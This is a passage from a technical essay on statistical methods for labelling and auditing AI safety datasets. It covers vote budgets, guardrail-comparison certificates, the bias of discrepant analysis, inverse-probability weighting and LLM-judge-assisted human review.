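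Telling a contested item from a difficult one with a clear answer is much harder. Separating an item that 60% of raters would flag from one that 50% would flag takes about 265 votes, if the team accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. Even a precise vote share may not show which kind of item it is. In Khetan and Oh's model, an answer could get 60% of the votes because perfectly careful raters divide 60 to 40 on the item, or because the item is perfectly clear but careless raters report what they see only 60% of the time.

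The team can tell these cases apart by switching to more reliable raters. With raters who report what they see 90% of the time, the majority grows to 90% on the clear item but is 58% on the divided one. If the better raters agree more, the earlier votes were slowly converging on an answer. If they are as divided as everyone else, the division is probably real.

The team can also show new raters something the earlier ones may have missed, such as the earlier part of a conversation or the relevant sentence of the policy. If the new raters mostly agree, the item was only difficult. A split suggests a real division if it follows a particular reading of the rule or if the same people repeat it across similar items. The team should then stop buying votes and find out whether the rule or the raters' values are responsible.

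An item that reaches its vote cap without a clear result needs its own status. A 3–2 vote at a cap of five is weak evidence for the majority label and equally weak evidence that the item is contested. If many items end this way, the cap is too low or the raters are too inaccurate. If the set's makers give all of these items their majority label, readers can't tell how many ended this way.

### When the next rating isn't worth its price

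For the set as a whole, the team should stop buying ratings when none is worth its price. A rating has value only if it could change a label, either alone or together with later ones. The table shows estimates of this value for the running example, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed harm as 20. Where one rating can't change the label, the team keeps buying until the label changes or a rating supports the current one, and the table shows the average value per rating.

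| Votes so far (harmful–safe) | Current label | Votes that would change it | Value of a rating, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | safe | one "harmful" | 0.40 |
| 1–0 | harmful | one "safe" | 0.37 |
| 2–1 | harmful | two "safe" | 0.28 |
| none | safe | one "harmful" | 0.12 |
| 2–0 | harmful | three "safe" | 0.11 |
| 0–1 | safe | two "harmful" | 0.02 |
| 0–2 | safe | two "harmful" | 0.001 |

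Entropy would rank 2–0 and 0–2 items equally, although another rating is worth about 100 times as much on a 2–0 item. The knowledge gradient, which counts only the effect of the next vote, would assign no value to another rating of a 2–0 item. Working backwards from the cap, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

Suppose a false alarm costs the team as much as 20 ratings, so one rating costs 0.05 of a false alarm. The team should then rate every output once and buy further ratings only for the 580 that the first rater flagged. If a false alarm costs as much as 100 ratings, it is also worth buying a second rating for the outputs that the first rater called safe. Once an output has two "safe" votes, a third rating is worth buying only if a false alarm costs more than about 900 ratings. A team that has a fixed budget but hasn't put a price on a false alarm can work down the table until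 the money runs out.

When harm is rare enough, even the first rating may not be worthwhile. Li and colleagues note that, with equal error costs, the best test uses no labels if the prevalence is lower than the cost of a rating divided by the cost of an error. In the running example, calling every output safe has an expected cost per output equal to that of 20 × 1% = 0.2 false alarms, so a rating that costs more than that is never worth buying.

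These values hold only if raters make independent mistakes, so they are too low for harms that most raters overlook. Any money the rule leaves unspent is better spent on a random audit than on more ordinary ratings.

### When no remaining label could change the ranking

A team that only wants to choose between guardrails can sometimes stop much earlier. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) defines a *certificate* as a set of labels that determines the winner whatever the remaining labels turn out to be. After each new label, a computer can check whether any assignment of the missing labels would change the winner. If none would, the team can stop. The check involves no probabilities, so repeating it doesn't increase the risk of error.

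When comparing two guardrails on plain accuracy, only the outputs on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 10,000 outputs, and guardrail A is right on 60% of those labelled so far. After 334 labels, A leads by about 67 and only 66 disputed outputs remain, so B can no longer catch up. The team can stop there, having labelled 3.3% of the set.

Kuboyama tested the method in 108 comparisons of four or eight classifiers on nine datasets. The classifiers disagreed on about 21% of the items on average. Labelling those items settled the ranking by accuracy every time, but it never settled a second ranking that also took the classifiers' confidence into account.

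That ranking uses AUGRC, a measure that orders a classifier's answers by confidence and gives more weight to errors among the most confident ones. Suppose guardrails A and B both call two replies safe, but A is more confident about the first and B about the second. If only the first reply is harmful, B ranks higher because A's error is in its more confident answer. If only the second is harmful, A ranks higher. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so labels that don't affect an accuracy ranking can decide this one. This matters to a team that uses a guardrail's confidence to choose which replies to send to human reviewers.

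For AUGRC, the smallest certificates contained 56% to 57% of the labels on average. Finding one usually takes more labels, because nobody knows in advance which will be useful. In ten further tests, Kuboyama compared three ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence on 10,000 images. The method needed 68% to 91% of the labels to identify the best of the three, and 50% to 67% when the choice only had to be within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC.

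Before buying any labels, a team can calculate the minimum number it will need from the classifiers' answers and confidence rankings alone. This calculation ruled out a budget of 20% of the labels in 96 of the 108 comparisons. If the money runs out before there is a certificate, the team can choose the classifier with the smallest possible shortfall and report how large that shortfall could be.

Certainty about the winner requires this many labels, but a random sample can identify the probable winner with far fewer. A certificate also applies only to the items in the set, and it assumes that each label is final. If the labels come from single ratings, the certificate identifies the winner according to those ratings, including their mistakes.

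The same check can show whether contested items matter to a ranking. The team leaves them unlabelled and asks whether any combination of labels would change the winner. Suppose raters have settled 370 of the 400 outputs on which the two guardrails disagree, and A leads by 50. Even if B were right about all 30 contested outputs, A would still lead by 20, so the team can report that A is more accurate without settling them.

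Such a result is harder to reach when some errors matter more than others. Kuboyama's check still works, because a wrong "safe" is always a missed harm and a wrong "harmful" is always a false alarm, so the team knows the weight of each possible mistake before labelling. But if a missed harm counts as much as 20 false alarms, three contested outputs that only B flagged could count against A as much as 60 false alarms. That would outweigh a lead of 50, so the team would have to settle some of those disputes before choosing a guardrail.

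## Whether selectively relabelled data still measure what they claim to

Suppose a language-model judge labels all 10,000 outputs in the running example, and the team wants to know how accurate the judge is. The team buys one human rating per output and pays an expert to rule wherever the judge and the human disagree. This corrects most of the wrong labels, but it makes the judge look better than it is, because the expert never sees the outputs that the judge and the human both got wrong.

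### Rechecking only the disagreements

Assume that the judge and the human each have the running example's error rates and err independently, and that the expert is always right. On average, the outputs then divide as follows:

| Judge and human | Outputs | Actually harmful | Labelled harmful after the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 97 | 72.25 | 97 |
| They disagree | 966 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
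| Both say "safe" | 8,937 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 122.5 |

The judge flagged all 97 outputs in the first row and half of the 25.5 harmful ones in the second, which makes 109.75 of the 122.5 outputs now labelled harmful. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 89.6%, compared with a true value of 85%. It flagged 580 outputs in total, so its apparent precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 109.75 / 580 = 18.9%, compared with a true value of 85 / 580 = 14.7%. The apparent prevalence of harmful outputs is 1.23% instead of 1%.

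The rulings reduce the number of wrong labels from 510 to 27 but make the estimate of the judge's precision less accurate. Against the human's labels alone, the judge's precision was 97 / 580 = 16.7%, which is closer to the truth than the 18.9% estimated after the rulings. A ruling in the judge's favour raises its score and a ruling against it leaves the score unchanged, but no ruling can correct an apparent success that was really a mistake.

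Sensitivity does get closer to its true value. Against the human's labels it was only 16.7%, because most of the human's flags were false alarms. But the improved labels favour the first judge over others. Suppose judge B has the same error rates as the first judge and errs independently of both the first judge and the human. Against the human's labels, the two judges score the same. Of the 122.5 outputs labelled harmful after the rulings, 97.75 are truly harmful and 24.75 are safe, so judge B flags about 84 of them. Its apparent sensitivity is 68.8%, which is 21 points below the first judge's, because the first judge's verdicts helped determine which outputs the expert saw.

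The distortion grows if the judge and the human tend to make the same mistakes. With the error correlation of 0.39 used earlier, they would both flag about 208 safe outputs. The first judge's apparent precision would then be 51%, and the apparent prevalence 3%.

### Why medical statisticians advise against it

Medical researchers have used the same procedure, which they call *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*, to evaluate diagnostic tests. They run a new test and an older one on every sample, then use a third test where the first two disagree. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, criticised the use of this procedure to evaluate DNA-based chlamydia tests. The resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) were too high, and a perfect third test would not have removed the bias.

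Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who has the disease. Defenders had claimed that discrepant analysis usually gave a less biased estimate of specificity than comparison with culture, the older method. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, take a middle position, showing that retesting always raises the estimates but that the original estimates can be too low or too high, so either set may be closer to the truth. The running example has one case of each.

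The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, agrees with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells manufacturers not to use results revised in this way to estimate a test's performance. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even if the best available test is used to resolve them.

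Its example has 220 patients. The new test and the older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The third test agrees with the new one on eight of the other nine, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But the first two tests gave the same wrong result for seven patients, whom nobody retested. The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%. The estimate is 90.9% when measured against the older test and 97.8% when measured against the revised results, so retesting moves it further from the truth.

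The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve apparent agreement. In the running example, this would raise the judge's agreement with the reference labels from 90.3% to 95.2%. Retesting the disagreements with an accurate test can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete or perfect reference and reports that methodologists typically advise against discrepant analysis. Laboratories have used it anyway. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, retesting raised the test's measured sensitivity for one bacterium from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) still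 reports that agreement on positive results was higher after retesting, at 95.3%. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes its retests but leaves them out of the performance figures.

A safety set has the same weakness if its makers accept every unanimous label, as GuardZoo's did, and someone then uses it to grade one of the models that supplied those labels.

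### Giving every item a chance of review

The team can fix this by having the expert also review some items the annotators agreed on. The team gives every item a known chance of review, selects items at random according to those chances, and weights each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance. This is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

Let Yᵢ be 1 if the expert would call item i harmful and 0 otherwise. Let πᵢ be the probability that the expert reviews the item, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the review takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of harmful items is

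H = Σ Rᵢ Yᵢ / πᵢ.

Only reviewed items contribute to the sum, so the team doesn't need expert labels for the rest. A harmful item with a one in ten chance of review contributes 10 if the expert reviews it and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each harmful item contributes 1 on average whatever its chance of review, as long as that chance is above zero, so H averages the true number of harmful items. Dividing H by the total number of items estimates the prevalence. To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the team computes the same sum over only the items the judge flagged and divides it by H.

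In the running example, one human rating per output leaves 20,000 ratings, which would pay for 2,000 expert rulings at ten ratings each. Suppose the expert reviews all 97 agreed flags, all 966 disagreements and a random tenth of the 8,937 outputs that both called safe. This takes about 1,957 rulings. The estimated number of harmful outputs is, on average,

72.25 + 25.5 + 0.225 × 10 = 100.

The estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 outputs. With the same number of rulings on outputs chosen at random, it would be about 20. The team can still concentrate on suspicious items, provided it doesn't ignore the rest.

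Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example with 3,000 medical samples. A new test and an imperfect older one divide the samples into four groups, and a perfect test checks 200 samples from each group. The new test's sensitivity is 90% measured against the older test and 95.6% measured against the weighted results of the perfect test. They calculate that the 800 perfect tests give the same precision as about 1,450 on randomly chosen samples.

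Most relabelling policies break the condition that every item has some chance of review. A policy that always takes the item with the highest uncertainty score gives many other items no chance, and weighting can't correct for items that are never sampled. The team has to draw items at random instead, with a higher probability for suspicious items and a minimum probability for the rest. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that this can improve the labels less than always taking the top items. The team also has to record each item's probability at the time of the draw, because it can't reliably reconstruct the probabilities later.

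### When the chance of review is very small

A method that is right on average can still produce an inaccurate estimate. In the plan above, the judge and the human both miss about two harmful outputs. About 79% of the time, the expert sees neither of them, and the estimate is about 98. If the expert sees one, it counts as ten, and the estimate is about 108.

If the expert reviews only one in a hundred of the agreed-safe outputs, the sample misses both harmful outputs about 98% of the time. Otherwise it usually catches one, which adds 100 to the estimate and roughly doubles it. The standard error rises from 4.5 to 15.

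A harmful item contributes 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of

1/π − 1.

If the draws are independent, the variance of H is a sum over the harmful items. A harmful item adds zero if the expert is certain to review it, 9 if the chance of review is one in ten and 999 if it is one in a thousand. The harmful items that looked safest when the team set the probabilities therefore add the most. If the sample misses them, the team usually can't tell from the sample, and the usual standard error will be too small.

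### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views C multiplied by a risk score s from a separate model. A language model then labels the selected items, and the estimate is

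Σ (CY / p) / Σ (C / p),

where p is the probability of selection at each draw. Because p is proportional to Cs, each selected item has a weight proportional to 1/s. An item with a risk score of 0.01 therefore counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

At the same labelling budget, samples drawn using both views and the risk score contained 6 to 11.4 times as many violations in three policy areas as samples drawn using views alone. The risk score affects only which items the language model labels, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation where the score predicted violations much less accurately, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the bias stayed at about 0.2% of the true value.

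Sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items with violations on about 0.5% of views, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the risk score made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to 20% of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

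They detect this problem by monitoring the *effective sample size*, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is an item's weight. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 3.9. In the fourth-power simulation, the effective sample size was about 1% of the number of labels. They advise using the mildest tilt that finds enough violations.

Weighting leaves labelling errors in place. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the language model wrongly flags another 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false alarms. A team that knows the labeller's sensitivity r and false-alarm rate f can correct the measured prevalence M:

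true prevalence = (M − f) / (r − f).

Single ratings in the running example flag 5.8% of outputs, and correcting for labeller error gives (0.058 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 1%, the true rate of harm. But if the team believes the false-alarm rate is 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 1.6%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 46,000 trusted labels on safe outputs. For rare harm, it is usually better to use a labeller with few false alarms than to correct for many.

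The labeller's error rates also have to be estimated from a properly weighted sample, since the labeller may make more mistakes on risky or popular content. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers for this purpose.

Another of its checks could bring back the problem of discrepant analysis. Analysts treat unexpected rises as suspect, and after an alert they ask policy experts to recheck the violations that most influence the estimate. Rechecking only items labelled as violations can lower the estimate but never raise it. After confirming a labelling problem, Dobi and colleagues re-estimate the error rates and correct the affected days with the formula above. This correction is sound if the new rates come from the random sample, but using the items that raised the alarm would bias it.

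### How many human reviews a judge can save

A judge's verdicts can also make the estimate more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* starts from a prediction mᵢ of the human rating for every item, based on the judge's verdict, and corrects it where a human has reviewed the item. The estimate is the average of

mᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ).

The second term averages Yᵢ − mᵢ, so the whole expression averages Yᵢ even if the prediction is poor. If the prediction is good, the weights magnify smaller errors.

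The paper uses this estimator to work out how many human reviews a study needs. Suppose it would need n* randomly chosen human reviews without a judge, and the judge rates N items. Let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Rearranging the paper's variance equation gives the required number of reviews:

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² n*/N).

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, the study needs 65 human reviews. More judge ratings would reduce that number only slightly, because it cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

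The saving is much smaller for rare harm. The running example's judge has an R² of 0.65 on a set that is half harmful, but only 0.12 at 1% prevalence, because most of its flags are then false alarms. A pilot on a balanced benchmark would therefore suggest that the judge can replace up to 65% of the human reviews, when it can replace at most 12% in ordinary traffic. This is an extreme case of the paper's warning that an unrepresentative pilot can lead to too few reviews.

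To estimate a prevalence of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, the team would need to review about 9,500 randomly chosen outputs without the judge, or 8,400 with it. If the team instead reviews a larger share of the outputs the judge flags than of the others, about 3,200 reviews are enough, provided the judge has rated a very large pool of outputs.

The paper also recommends reviewing different groups at different rates. In one example, the judge predicts human ratings well in one group of 500 items (R² = 0.8) and poorly in another (R² = 0.3), and the best plan takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second. Across the cases in the paper, varying the rate saves at most 12.9% of the reviews. The paper's formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in every group. In the running example, about 15% of the flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.16%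 of the others, so the savings are larger.

### Checking the estimate while the audit continues

A team that recalculates its estimate after each review and stops when the interval looks narrow enough can make the same mistake as one that tests an item after every vote. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a method called AAELI in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. It allows a team to check its estimate continuously and to change review probabilities as results come in.

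Several cheap language models first judge each new item. AAELI predicts the human label and how uncertain that prediction is, using only earlier reviews. It sets the chance of human review in proportion to the standard deviation of the human label, but never below a fixed minimum. That chance can depend on everything the team already knows, but not on the human label it is about to request. Weighting then works as before.

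The interval comes from a betting argument. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong, at odds that would be fair if it were right. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method discards a value once its gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the 95% interval. Because the 5% limit covers the whole series of bets, the team can check the interval after every item and stop whenever it likes.

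This freedom makes the intervals wider. In simulations with 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels, the final interval was about 0.054 wide on average, compared with 0.034 for an interval calculated only once, at the end.

Gao and colleagues compared AAELI with four other methods on three real datasets. To estimate how often a model agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, AAELI needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, and the best alternative needed about 1,100. The numbers were 483 and 566 for the average political leaning of news articles, and 616 and 742 for the share of headlines that contained misinformation.

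In one comparison, the researchers needed markedly more labels when they reviewed items in proportion to the judges' disagreement than when they reviewed items uniformly at random. The judges' disagreement was a poor guide to how uncertain the human label was. The intervals remained valid, but they were wider for the same number of labels.

In the running example, disagreement is a better guide. The rule would make a disputed output about ten times as likely to be reviewed as one both called safe. But it would make an output both flagged nearly three times as likely to be reviewed as a disputed one, because about a quarter of agreed flags are wrong.

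The validity of AAELI's intervals doesn't depend on good judges. In simulations, the intervals kept their stated coverage when all the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they failed together on about 8% of items. But none of the tests involved a rare outcome, since the true averages were between 0.50 and 0.62. In the experiments, AAELI reviewed items at a constant rate until it had at least 30 human labels. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, 30 random labels would include no harmful output about 74% of the time, so AAELI would have almost no data for learning where harm occurs. Its intervals would still be valid, but a safety team might need many more labels than these experiments suggest, or a review rule based on previously known harms.

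### Whose judgement the estimate reproduces

Weighting lets the reviewed items represent the whole set, but the result still only estimates how the reviewers would label that set. Both *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* and Gao and colleagues treat human labels as correct and leave inconsistent reviewers for later work. In DICES-350, the experts called many more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, so even a perfectly weighted audit would report a much higher unsafe rate with the experts as reviewers than with the crowd.

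Who should supply the reference label depends on what the team wants to measure, and it need not be an expert. To measure how often people would object to an output, the team can ask one randomly chosen member of the relevant population about each selected item, then use the same weights to calculate the average share of people who object. To measure how often outputs break its policy, the team needs reviewers who apply that policy.

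Evaluators also need to decide explicitly how to count contested items. For test results that are neither positive nor negative, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. A safety team could do the same. If 1% of the outputs it evaluates are clearly harmful and another 1% are contested, it would report a harmful-output rate between 1% and 2%, and readers could see how much the result depends on the disputed judgements.

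When there is no accepted reference standard and no panel can construct one, the FDA recommends reporting "agreement" with a named comparison method instead of sensitivity and specificity. By the same reasoning, a guardrail's makers should report that it flags 85% of the outputs their policy team considers harmful, not 85% of harmful outputs.
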